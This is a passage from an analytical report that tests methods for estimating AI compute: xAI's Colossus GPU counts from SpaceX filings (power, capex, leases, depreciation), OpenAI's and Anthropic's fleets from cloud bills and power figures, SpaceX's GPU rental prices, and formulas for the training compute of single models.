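| AI capex | $0.46 billion | $5.63 billion | $12.73 billion | $7.72 billion |

### Power per GPU and the missing 250 megawatts

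Chip counts and power figures are both available for these clusters, so we can test the power method again. At Epoch AI's 1,453 watts per installed H100, the first cluster's 130 megawatts would supply 89,000 GPUs, an error ratio of 0.89. The same calculation gives 0.91 for the GB200s and 0.90 for the GB300s. All three estimates are about 10% too low, which needs an explanation because the method was only about 1% off for CoreWeave's 2024 additions.

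The most likely explanation is that SpaceX's "compute power" covers little more than the servers. Epoch AI starts from the server ratings (1,833 watts per GPU for the GB200 and 1,944 for the GB300) and usually adds 14% for other equipment. SpaceX's figures are only 2 to 4% above those ratings. An analyst who left out the 14% would have overestimated the three clusters by 2 to 4%.

The 1.0 gigawatt figure is harder to interpret. The three clusters in the table use 560 megawatts between them, but Colossus has grown since its first cluster to about 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, numbers that Epoch AI considers well supported by company statements. At SpaceX's own watts per GPU, Colossus would use about 317 megawatts and the two clusters at Colossus II would use 430, or roughly 750 in total. The remaining 250 megawatts could power about 125,000 more GB300s. Part of the next phase may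 already have been running, or SpaceX may have counted capacity that was ready for chips it had not yet installed. In a later earnings presentation, which Epoch AI cites, SpaceX called the 1.0 gigawatt "nameplate" capacity and dated it to 31 March 2026.

Converting the headline figure directly into chips could therefore give an estimate that is much too high. A gigawatt of GB200s would be about 1.2 million H100e, while the GPUs identified at the two sites total 832,000 H100e.

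### Estimates made before the filing

The earliest estimate is Omdia's, of about 200,000 Hoppers for xAI and Tesla together in 2024. The filing confirms only the first 100,000 at Colossus. Epoch AI thinks these were running by September 2024 and that a second 100,000 had followed by February 2025. It estimates by interpolation that 167,000 were running at the end of 2024, with a range of 139,000 to 195,000.

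If xAI had bought only those 167,000 GPUs by December, Omdia's total of 200,000 would leave 33,000 for Tesla. But chips that went into service in January or February had probably left the supplier before the new year. In that case xAI alone may have bought all 200,000, and Omdia's figure would be too low by the number Tesla bought. The evidence on Microsoft also suggested an underestimate. Omdia's estimate may not have been independent of xAI's announcements, because xAI had already revealed its 100,000-GPU cluster when Omdia's figures came out in December 2024.

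The forum writer who had estimated the fleets of Microsoft and Google openly based the xAI estimate on Musk's statement that the company would have 300,000 Blackwells running in the summer of 2025. The writer allowed for some exaggeration and projected 200,000 to 400,000 by the end of the year. The range was centered on Musk's number but gave xAI a few more months to reach it.

Based on Epoch AI's dates, xAI had about 140,000 Blackwells running at the end of 2025, with 30,000 at Colossus and the first 110,000 at Colossus II. The projection was therefore too high by a factor of 1.4 to 2.9. It looks more accurate as an estimate of chips owned. If xAI had already received all 110,000 GB300s for the second cluster at Colossus II, it owned 250,000 Blackwells, which is within the projected range. Musk's target was much further off, since the first cluster at Colossus II probably did not start running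 until about October.

The most accurate of the early estimates came from photographs of cooling equipment. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), an article for SemiAnalysis, counted 119 air-cooled chillers at Colossus II by 22 August 2025. Almost all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which the chillers remove, so cooling capacity indicates how many servers a site can hold. The article put the capacity at roughly 200 megawatts, enough for about 110,000 GB200s. SpaceX's figures, published eight months later, were 210 megawatts and about 110,000 GB200s, so the error ratios are 0.95 for power and 1.00 for chips.

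The chip count may not have come from the chillers alone. Dividing 200 megawatts by the GB200's server rating gives 109,000, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also wrote that xAI had an allocation of chips from Nvidia, and they could have known its size. They also cited a post by Musk, but only as evidence that some racks were in place by July. They estimated what the building could cool and noted that xAI still had to raise the money for the GPUs, so the building could have had all 119 chillers and still been half empty.

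### Epoch AI's 550,000

Epoch AI puts the two Colossus sites at 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, based on 200,000 Hoppers plus 140,000 Blackwells at 2.53 H100e each. This agrees perfectly with the filing because Epoch AI took the GB200 count from the filing and the rest from other company statements. The figure therefore can't count as a successful estimate, although it is probably the best available description of the fleet.

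Epoch AI did have to estimate the timing. SpaceX said it brought the second cluster at Colossus II online in 64 days, but not when that work began. If it began as soon as the first cluster was running in October, the second would have been running by the end of December, and the total would have been 832,000 H100e instead of 554,000. Epoch AI's satellite-based model still showed only the first cluster in January 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the second came online by April. It gives a one-in-three chance that part of the second was running at the end of 2025. Even with exact chip counts, a disclosure that omits a start date can leave the total on a given day uncertain by 50%.

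xAI also rents computing power. It used 20,000 H100s from Oracle to train Grok 2 in 2024, and may have kept them. The filing gives only indirect evidence on how much it rents now. SpaceX reported that the AI segment's spending on infrastructure and cloud computing rose by about $1.85 billion in 2025, without separating the two. Epoch AI guesses that $1 billion to $2 billion a year went on cloud computing, which at $2 an hour would pay for 57,000 to 114,000 H100e. Its median for everything outside the two Colossus sites is 61,000, and its estimate of all the computing power xAI used is 635,000 H100e, with a range of 587,000 to 787,000.

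### Counting the GPUs from capex

An analyst with only the capex figures would have had to assume a cost per GPU. The estimates in the table use $40,000 for 2024, when xAI was installing Hoppers, and $60,000 for 2025, when most of the new GPUs were Blackwells. The 2024 figure is about what CoreWeave paid per GPU for its technology equipment that year. The table compares these estimates with the number of GPUs that went into service at the two sites, using Epoch AI's dates.

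| Year | AI capex | Assumed cost per GPU | Estimate | GPUs put into service | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $5.63 billion | $40,000 | 141,000 | 167,000 | 0.84 |
| 2025 | $12.73 billion | $60,000 | 212,000 | 173,000 | 1.23 |
| Both years | $18.36 billion | | 353,000 | 340,000 | 1.04 |

The two-year estimate is much closer than the method justifies, because it was too low in the first year and too high in the second, for unrelated reasons. It also depends on changing the price for 2025. Keeping the price at $40,000 would have given 318,000 GPUs that year, 84% too many. The comparison figures are also partly estimates, since the filing confirms only 210,000 of the 340,000 GPUs.

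### Leased chips

Part of the shortfall in 2024 probably comes from leasing. In its note on leases, SpaceX reports that it obtained $1.69 billion of assets that year under finance leases. A finance lease resembles buying on credit, in that the company gets the use of the equipment and records both an asset and a debt. It pays no purchase price up front, so nothing appears in capex. SpaceX does not describe the assets in the note, but they were most likely AI equipment, given how much xAI was installing. At $40,000 per GPU, $1.69 billion would buy about 42,000 GPUs. Adding these raises the 2024 estimate from 141,000 to 183,000 and the error ratio from 0.84 to 1.10.

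Making the same correction for 2025 would probably make the estimate worse. In November 2025 an xAI subsidiary sold AI equipment to an investor and leased it back. The deal did not qualify as a sale under accounting rules, so SpaceX kept the equipment on its books and recorded a debt, which stood at $4.5 billion at the end of the year. *SpaceX Debt Jumped to $23 Billion Last Year* (Pau and Weinberg, 2026) identified the investor as Valor Equity Partners and the equipment as AI infrastructure such as chips. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, is on SpaceX's board.

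If xAI bought the equipment before selling it, the purchase is already in the $12.73 billion, and adding the $4.5 billion would count the same chips twice. The cash flow figures suggest this happened. SpaceX received at least $16.1 billion from AI borrowing and similar financing in 2025. The new loans and notes listed in the filing total $11.0 billion, which leaves about $5.1 billion, and the Valor deal is the only other arrangement large enough to explain most of it. So SpaceX apparently received Valor's money as cash and paid for the equipment as ordinary capex. An analyst who added the $4.5 billion would have estimated 287,000 GPUs for 2025, 66% too many.

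Both arrangements put leased chips in xAI's data centres, but an analyst has to add the first to capex and leave the second out. Before the filing, outsiders had no reliable way to tell them apart. Analysts who counted Nvidia's sales instead could also have missed xAI's leased GPUs, by attributing them to the investor that bought them or leaving them unattributed.

The sums have since grown, and the filing lists three equipment leases with Valor under which xAI's subsidiary will pay a total of $20.2 billion. These payments cover Valor's financing costs and profit as well as the equipment, so the total is not the equipment's price. At $60,000 per GPU, $20.2 billion would buy 337,000 GPUs, more than all the Blackwells that xAI is known to have had running by April 2026.

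### Chips paid for but not yet running

The overestimate for 2025 has a different cause, construction in progress, which also distorted CoreWeave's capex in 2023. If SpaceX had paid for all 110,000 GB300s in the second cluster at Colossus II by the end of December, xAI bought 283,000 GPUs in 2025 and the estimate of 212,000 was 25% too low. If it had paid for none of them, the estimate was 23% too high. The number bought is probably somewhere in between, so the capex estimate could be close to it and still be wrong about the number running.

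The estimate for the first quarter of 2026 has the same problem. Capex of $7.72 billion at $60,000 per GPU gives 129,000 GPUs. The second cluster probably went into service around then, but SpaceX may have paid for much of it in 2025, and some of the first-quarter spending must have gone to the next phase of 220,000 GPUs.

The timing matters less when spending is added up over a longer period. From the start of 2024 to March 2026, AI capex came to $26.1 billion, or $27.8 billion with the 2024 finance leases. At the assumed prices, the 200,000 Hoppers and 250,000 Blackwells identified at the two sites would have cost $23.0 billion. The remaining $4.8 billion of the larger total could have paid for 80,000 GPUs for the next phase, or for things other than GPUs.

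Depreciation excludes unfinished equipment, because a company starts to depreciate a machine only when it is ready for use. SpaceX reports that GPU depreciation in its AI research costs was $1.67 billion higher in 2025 than in 2024. If a GPU loses its value evenly over five years, that means $8.4 billion more hardware in service on average, or 209,000 GPUs at $40,000 each. A six-year life, which Epoch AI assumes for Colossus, gives 251,000. Epoch AI's dates for the clusters imply that the average number running rose by roughly 200,000. The depreciation estimate is reasonable for such a simple calculation, but depreciation on some GPUs that serve Grok's users may be recorded elsewhere in the accounts, and a four-year life would give only 167,000.

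### What else is in the capex

Some of the AI segment's spending had little to do with GPUs in Memphis. The segment, which already included X, spent $463 million in 2023, before Colossus existed. In 2024 the company made a tax arrangement with an unnamed municipality that covered $700 million of new servers and networking equipment, which may have been for another site. In 2025 xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla, probably including many of the large batteries that Colossus uses to steady its power supply.

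SpaceX's capex also excludes the turbines bought by its joint venture with Solaris, a company that rents out gas turbines. The venture supplies generating equipment for Colossus II, but SpaceX owns 49.9% of it and does not consolidate it. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected the venture to own about 900 megawatts of turbines. A company that bought its own power plant would have a higher capex per GPU for the same cluster.

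Rebates also make the price per GPU uncertain. At the end of 2025 SpaceX was owed $597 million in rebates and credits, and in the first quarter of 2026 its cash receipts from product rebates were $1.2 billion higher than a year earlier. SpaceX lists those receipts separately from capex. If they were for GPUs, SpaceX paid less for its chips than the capex figures suggest, and an analyst who divided capex by the price after rebates would overestimate the number of GPUs.

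### The deleted $2.7 million per megawatt

An earlier draft of the prospectus seemed to offer a much simpler way to estimate costs. It put the cost of building the first two clusters at Colossus II at $2.7 million per megawatt, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, but SpaceX removed the figure before publication. The article, which draws on a review of the draft by the data company PitchBook, compared this cost with the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays SpaceX to rent computing power, and concluded that SpaceX would recover its AI infrastructure spending in under a month.

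The figure can't include the GPUs. The two clusters have 430 megawatts of compute power, so at $2.7 million per megawatt they would have cost $1.16 billion. Spread over 220,000 GPUs, that is about $5,300 each, far less than Nvidia charges for the chip alone. In the published filing, SpaceX makes a vaguer claim, that its "data center construction costs" per megawatt were considerably lower than industry benchmarks. The deleted number therefore almost certainly covered only the building, power and cooling.

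At $60,000 per GPU, the two clusters would have cost $13.2 billion, or about $31 million per megawatt. Recovering that sum at $1.25 billion a month would take more than ten months, before counting operating costs. The comparison is also loose because Anthropic's payments cover all of Colossus but only part of Colossus II. An analyst who used the deleted figure to convert capex into power would make an even larger mistake, concluding that the $12.73 billion the AI segment spent in 2025 bought 4.7 gigawatts, nearly five times what SpaceX reported for both sites together.

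## OpenAI and Anthropic: inferring compute from cloud bills, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so their own capital spending is almost useless for estimating how much computing power they use. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). That would have bought about 8,000 GPUs at $60,000 each. Anthropic's compute bill for the same six months was $8.9 billion.

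Analysts therefore divide the cloud bill by an assumed hourly price. Outsiders can now check parts of this calculation because OpenAI has published its power capacity, Anthropic's prospectus gives its spending, and SpaceX's filings show what it charges two customers for GPUs.

### OpenAI's power figures

OpenAI's figures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts for the ends of 2023, 2024 and 2025 are company statements, and the last was partly a forecast. OpenAI's chart, reproduced in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), labels the 2025 figure "2025E". Epoch AI measured the chart's bars to look for more precise values, but OpenAI seems to have drawn them from the rounded numbers.

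Epoch AI converts power capacity into chip numbers much as it did for CoreWeave, by assuming that each year's new capacity had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's recent sales. The deployment lag matters most for 2025, because with a longer lag, fewer of the new chips would be Blackwells and each megawatt would supply less computing power.

Epoch AI built a second model from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The table shows both models' medians in H100e, with 90% ranges in brackets.

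| Date | Spending model | Power model | Spending ÷ power |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1.32 |
| End of 2025 | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 0.94 |

Each ratio compares two estimates, so neither is a true error ratio. Epoch AI already had OpenAI's power figures when it published the spending model. But the two estimates use quite different inputs, and the 6% gap for 2025 is small given the width of their ranges.

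The 2025 result also supports Epoch AI's view that OpenAI meant IT power. If OpenAI had meant facility power, its 1.9 gigawatts would have supported just over 1 million H100e, and the spending estimate would have been more than 50% too high.

Both models probably leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models to its own customers. Before 2026, OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from those sales and did not pay for the computing. Epoch AI thinks this capacity could be up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet. If it counts as OpenAI's, both estimates are too low, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

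The spending figures come from press reports, but the one for 2025 can be roughly checked. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, OpenAI's audited accounts, which a journalist made public, show total costs of $34 billion, with close to half paid to Microsoft. That is nearly $17 billion, slightly more than the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on all its cloud computing. OpenAI also rented from other companies, so either the $16.3 billion is somewhat low or the payments to Microsoft covered more than computing.

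### From a year's bill to a year-end fleet

Most of the 2024 gap comes from turning the annual bill into a rate of spending on 31 December. If spending grew at a steady percentage rate across both years, the formula is:

year-end rate = annual total × *g* ÷ (1 − e^−*g*), where *g* = ln(next year's total ÷ this year's total)

OpenAI's bill grew 2.4-fold between 2024 and 2025, so *g* is 0.87. The formula gives a spending rate of $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024, 50% more than the $6.8 billion OpenAI spent during that year. At that rate, Epoch AI's figure of 506,000 H100e would imply a price of about $2.30 per H100e-hour.

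This adjustment is larger than the gap between the two models. Without it, $6.8 billion at $2.30 an hour would pay for 338,000 H100e, 12% below the power model instead of 32% above it. Its size depends on when spending grew, which annual totals don't show. If OpenAI's spending had risen slowly in 2024 and then jumped in 2025, the year-end rate could have been $7.7 billion, and the two models' estimates would have matched. Epoch AI trusts the power model more, partly because it doesn't need this adjustment.

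But slow growth in 2024 is unlikely, since OpenAI's figures show that its power capacity tripled that year. In the power model, the fleet grew from about 100,000 H100e to 384,000. If it grew by the same number of chips each month, the year-end fleet was about 1.6 times the average, so an adjustment of 1.5 was, if anything, too small.

A low price assumption fits the power figures better. The fleet on that path averaged 242,000 H100e, and dividing $6.8 billion by its hours gives $3.20 per H100e-hour. Starting from 0.25 gigawatts in 2023, instead of the rounded 0.2, still gives just over $3. H100s rented for around $3 in 2023, so OpenAI may have been paying under contracts it signed that year. It also still had many A100s, which probably cost more per unit of computing power, and the bill may have included storage and other services.

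The same calculation for 2025 gives about $1.75 per H100e-hour, close to the price implied by the spending model, which is why the two models agree for that year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which provides another way to estimate its annual spending rate at the end of 2025. The estimate is $24 billion using growth from 2024 to 2025, and $27 billion using growth from 2025 to the planned 2026 total. The choice changes the estimated fleet by about 11%.

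### Anthropic's bill in the press and in the prospectus

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders had only press reports of Anthropic's compute spending. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, about four weeks after newspapers reported details of a draft.

| Period | Press reports | Prospectus | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.5 billion | about $2.4 billion | about 1.0 |
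| 2025 | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | 0.93 |
| First quarter of 2026 | about $3 billion | about $3.4 billion | 0.9 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about $6 billion (planned) | $5.6 billion | 1.07 |

The $7.33 billion comes from *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (Kanchwala, 2026), which describes it as a threefold jump from 2024. The table's prospectus figure for 2024 is calculated as a third of that amount, so the 2024 ratio is approximate. The second-quarter figure comes from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The first-quarter figure is the half-year total of $8.945 billion from *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) minus the second-quarter figure.

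These are good results for leaked numbers. The press reports' total for the first half of 2026 was also almost exactly right, although spending rose by about 64% between the two quarters rather than doubling as forecast. Epoch AI had allowed for an error of 20% in either direction in the 2024 and 2025 figures, and the actual errors were smaller.

Part of the remaining difference for 2025 may come from definitions, because the prospectus reports "compute and infrastructure", which could include things other than rented chips. The press total also seems to be based on late projections. Epoch AI cites a report of $4.1 billion for training and uses Anthropic's expected revenue and gross margin to calculate another $2.7 billion for serving customers, which brings the total to $6.8 billion.

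Estimating the compute bill from the cost of serving customers would have been riskier. That cost was 40% of the bill on those 2025 figures, but less than a third in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). An analyst who knew the exact cost of serving customers in that half-year but still assumed a 40% share would have estimated the total bill at no more than $7.5 billion, at least 17% too low.

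The half-year figures can also be used to check how Epoch AI converted annual bills into a year-end rate. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024, with a range of $2.73 billion to $4.47 billion. It used only the two annual totals and a guess that growth was somewhat faster late in 2025. The prospectus shows that Anthropic spent $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025. Fitting a growth curve to that figure and a 2024 total of roughly $2.4 billion gives a year-end rate of $3.7 billion, so Epoch AI's estimate was about 3% too low. The 2024 total is uncertain, but any value from $2.2 billion to $2.7 billion gives a rate between about $3.5 billion and $3.9 billion.

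Quarterly figures make the annual rate at the end of 2025 easier to calculate. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which leaves $2.95 billion for the fourth quarter. Averaging that with the first quarter of 2026 and multiplying by four gives about $12.7 billion a year. Applying the growth formula to the press totals would have given $10.8 billion, 15% too low. The same formula gives $12.1 billion with the prospectus totals, so most of the error came from the press totals rather than the assumption of steady growth.

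All these figures are in dollars, so they confirm how much Anthropic spent but not how many chips it used. Epoch AI converted Anthropic's 2024 spending rate at $1.95 per H100e-hour and got 209,000 H100e, with a range of 145,000 to 298,000. If Anthropic had paid the $3.20 that OpenAI's power figures imply for the same year, its fleet would have been 128,000 H100e, which is below that range. Anthropic probably paid less, because it used some cheaper chips designed by Google and Amazon, but nobody has published its price for 2024.

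### 42% of the spending and 74% of the power

For 2025, Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's fleet from power instead. In a memo to its investors, OpenAI had put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of the year. That is 74% of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts, but Anthropic's reported bill of $6.8 billion was 42% of OpenAI's.

Epoch AI suggested several explanations for the mismatch, including late growth in Anthropic's spending, cheaper or less efficient chips, and different accounting. The prospectus makes it possible to estimate how much some of these contributed.

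Correcting Anthropic's bill to $7.33 billion raises its spending from 42% to 45% of OpenAI's. Timing accounts for a few more points. Anthropic did 40% of its 2025 spending in the fourth quarter, but OpenAI's bill was also growing quickly. At the end of the year, Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of $12.7 billion, about half of OpenAI's estimated $24 billion to $27 billion.

Differences in chip efficiency also explain some of the gap. Amazon's Trainium2, which Epoch AI thinks made up about half of Anthropic's fleet by power, supplies less computing power per megawatt than Nvidia's Blackwell. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e, or 68% of OpenAI's 1.74 million. Raising Trainium2's assumed share from 20% to 80% lowers the Anthropic estimate by only 15%.

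That leaves Anthropic with about 68% of OpenAI's computing power for about half the money. Anthropic would have had to pay about $1.22 per H100e-hour, roughly a quarter to a third less than OpenAI's $1.60 to $1.80. This is quite plausible. SemiAnalysis surveys from August 2025, which Epoch AI uses in its Meta model, imply $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour for Nvidia chips on three-year contracts. Custom chips can be cheaper still. SemiAnalysis estimated that a Google TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to run than a GB200 of similar speed, although Google may not pass all of that saving on to its customers.

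The accounting difference that Epoch AI could identify makes the puzzle slightly harder to explain. Anthropic pays for the computing when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells Anthropic's models, while OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent computing at Microsoft. Epoch AI thinks such sales used about 10% of Anthropic's compute. Excluding that spending, Anthropic's share would be lower than 45%.

The memo could also be wrong. If Anthropic had paid the same price as OpenAI, its year-end spending would have covered between 815,000 and 906,000 H100e, near the bottom of Epoch AI's range of 842,000 to 1.72 million. A competitor's memo is weak evidence, but OpenAI was writing to its own investors and had more reason to understate Anthropic's capacity than to exaggerate it. Epoch AI's counts of Trainium2 chips at two Amazon campuses also support a high figure, because those chips alone would need about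 0.9 gigawatts.

Anthropic's growth is hard to measure because the estimation method changed. Epoch AI's estimates rise 5.7-fold, from 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million a year later, while the spending rate rose about 3.4-fold. Chips got cheaper per unit of computing power, but some of the difference may come from basing the 2024 estimate on a cloud bill and the 2025 estimate on a rival's power estimate.

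### What SpaceX charges for a GPU

Prices for large, long-term rentals are usually secret. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out that Anthropic's biggest known exception, a deal with SpaceX, became public through SpaceX's filing, months before Anthropic published its own. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus and part of Colossus II. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026.

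The table shows the error an analyst would make by estimating the number of GPUs from each bill at $3 per GPU-hour. The calculations use a total of 325,000 GPUs for Anthropic, made up of about 230,000 at Colossus and 95,000 GB200s at Colossus II. They also use Epoch AI's assumption that Google's GPUs are Blackwells, and a month of 730 hours.

| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
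| GPUs | 325,000 | 110,000 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $5.27 | $11.46 |
| GPUs inferred at $3 | 571,000 | 420,000 |
| Error ratio | 1.76 | 3.8 |
| H100e | 516,000 | 278,000 |
| Price per H100e-hour | $3.32 | $4.53 |

The analyst would have overestimated Anthropic's GPU count by nearly 250,000 and Google's by more than 300,000. Some of the error comes from counting GPUs of different speeds as equal. If the analyst had treated the $3 as a price per H100e-hour, the estimates in H100e would have been 11% too high for Anthropic and 51% too high for Google.

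The price Anthropic pays per GPU-hour depends on how much of Colossus II it rents. It would be $6.12 with 50,000 GPUs there and $4.51 with 150,000, so $3 is too low in either case.

Both contracts look expensive even for the chips involved. At the August 2025 survey prices of $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $3.30 for a GB200, a fleet like the one Anthropic rents would have cost about $2.10 per GPU-hour. Epoch AI says GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026 because computing power was scarce, which would raise that to $2.70, roughly half of what Anthropic agreed to pay. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may be paying a large premium. That would make sense for a company that needed a working data centre within weeks, since few others of that size were probably available.

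Google's price is harder to explain. If its GPUs are GB300s, the survey price was $3.96 per GPU-hour, or about $5.15 after the 30% increase, and Google agreed to pay more than twice that. The contract may include services besides the GPUs, or Google may have accepted a very high price for capacity it could not build in time.

In 2024, CoreWeave's customers paid $1.44 an hour per GPU, mostly under long-term contracts. The Google contract costs eight times as much per GPU, and about three times as much per H100e if all of CoreWeave's GPUs that year are counted as H100s. An analyst who knows a developer's exact bill but not what kind of contract it signed can therefore be wrong about its computing power by a factor of three.

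### Anthropic's bill in late 2026

A single average price became even less reliable for Anthropic during 2026. Sacra puts its compute and infrastructure expense at $9.86 billion in the third quarter, 78% more than in the second. At a constant price, its computing power would have grown by the same percentage. But Anthropic attributed a fall in its profit margin mainly to $5 billion of higher-cost, short-term compute, about half the quarter's bill. If that compute cost twice as much per H100e as the rest, and Anthropic had used none of it in the second quarter, its computing power would have grown by only 33%. The true increase was probably between 33% and 78%, because Anthropic was already renting from SpaceX in the second quarter.

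Estimates of what Anthropic has ordered also depend heavily on the price. Forlini reports that Anthropic signed deals with SpaceX between May and October 2026 worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Three years at $1.25 billion a month would account for $45 billion of this, leaving about $75 billion. If that were spread over another three years of use, it would be enough to rent around 960,000 GPUs at $3 an hour, but only 250,000 at the price Google agreed to pay.

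Treating total commitments as one year's spending can greatly overstate a company's computing power. Anthropic's commitments run for many years, but Kanchwala wrote that it had committed to spend $518 billion on computing and infrastructure "in the coming year". At $2 an hour, that would rent 30 million H100e for a year, well above the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI thinks the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025. Sacra reports that the commitments had reached about $895 billion by the amended filing of 2 November, of which $69.8 billion was due in the following twelve months.

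Anthropic will spend some of that money on leases rather than ordinary cloud bills. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it has begun leasing computing capacity in data centres that partners will build and manage for it. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. A cloud provider's hourly price includes the provider's profit, so an analyst who applies it to these leases would probably underestimate how many chips they cover. Global Data Center Hub adds that some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, so analysts may also have to separate the cost of electricity from the cost of the chips.

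## Estimates of the computation used to train single models, 2023 to 2026

A cloud bill shows roughly how many chips OpenAI or Anthropic rents, but not how much of that computing power went into any one model. The EU's AI Act applies stricter rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (1 followed by 25 zeros), so regulators need estimates for single models too. A few developers publish a model's training compute, or enough detail to calculate it. Most of the best-known models, including GPT-4, have no official figure.

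### Two ways to count operations

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, describes two main calculations. The size formula uses the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments into which developers split text. For each token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about 6. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training, gives a typical range of 5 to 8 for this total.

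Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. An analyst who put 671 billion into the formula would overestimate its training compute by a factor of 18.

The hardware formula needs no information about the model:

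training compute = chips × seconds × rated operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that a training run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30 to 50%. The rated speed depends on the number format. An H100 is rated at about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second and twice as many 8-bit ones, so choosing the wrong rating doubles or halves the estimate. Epoch AI prefers the size formula when it has the inputs, because the hardware formula usually requires guessing the utilisation.

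An analyst who knows only what a run cost can divide the cost by an hourly price to get chip-hours, then use the hardware formula. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 H100s for four months. That takes 57.6 million GPU-hours, which cost about $115 million at $2 an hour. At 40% utilisation:

57.6 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Estimates of training compute based on spending depend heavily on the assumed price and utilisation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) used prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour and utilisation of 15 to 35% for two Chinese developers. With those ranges, $115 million could buy from 2 × 10²⁵ to almost 10 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

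### Models with published details

Published details allow both calculations for three models. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the size of Llama 3.1 405B and the amount of text it was trained on, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites the model's GPU-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains all the inputs for V3. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the same inputs for Apertus-70B, an open model from Switzerland. The table assumes 40% utilisation and uses the 16-bit rating throughout.

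| Model | Size formula (FLOP) | GPU-hours | Hardware formula (FLOP) | Hardware ÷ size | Utilisation at which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 30.84 million | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.16 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (main run) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.66 million | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.15 | 35% |
| Apertus-70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | about 6 million | 8.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.36 | 29% |

Only Llama's total can be compared with a figure from the developer. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the size formula's result for 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta may well have used the same formula, so the match is weak evidence that the formula is accurate. The hardware estimate is 16% higher than Meta's figure.

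The hardware formula gives higher results for all three models because the assumed 40% utilisation was too high. At 50%, which is still within Epoch AI's typical range, the ratios would be between 1.44 and 1.70. Some of the GPU-hours may have been used for work outside the main run. If so, the chips were more efficient during the run than the last column indicates.

Knowing that DeepSeek did much of V3's training in 8-bit arithmetic could have made the hardware estimate worse. For 8-bit arithmetic, Denain and Wu use a rating of 1,513 trillion operations per second on the H800, the H100 variant that DeepSeek used. With that rating and 40% utilisation, the estimate is 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 77% above the result of the size formula. To match the formula, an analyst using the faster rating would also have had to lower utilisation to about 23%.

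*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated V3's chip-hours more accurately than its cost. Using its own general formulas, it predicted 2.5 million GPU-hours and $2.9 million, which are 0.90 and 0.52 times the 2.8 million hours and $5.6 million that DeepSeek had reported. Most of the cost error comes from the hourly price, since the prediction implies about $1.16 per GPU-hour and DeepSeek assumed $2.

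Comparing the two formulas can also expose a bad assumption. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2.1 million H100-hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, but no token count. At 40% utilisation, that is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model uses about 5 billion parameters per token, so the size formula would require 100 trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as V3, which seems unlikely. OpenAI probably spent much of the time on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the results. Chips achieve much lower utilisation in that work because the model spends much of the time writing answers.

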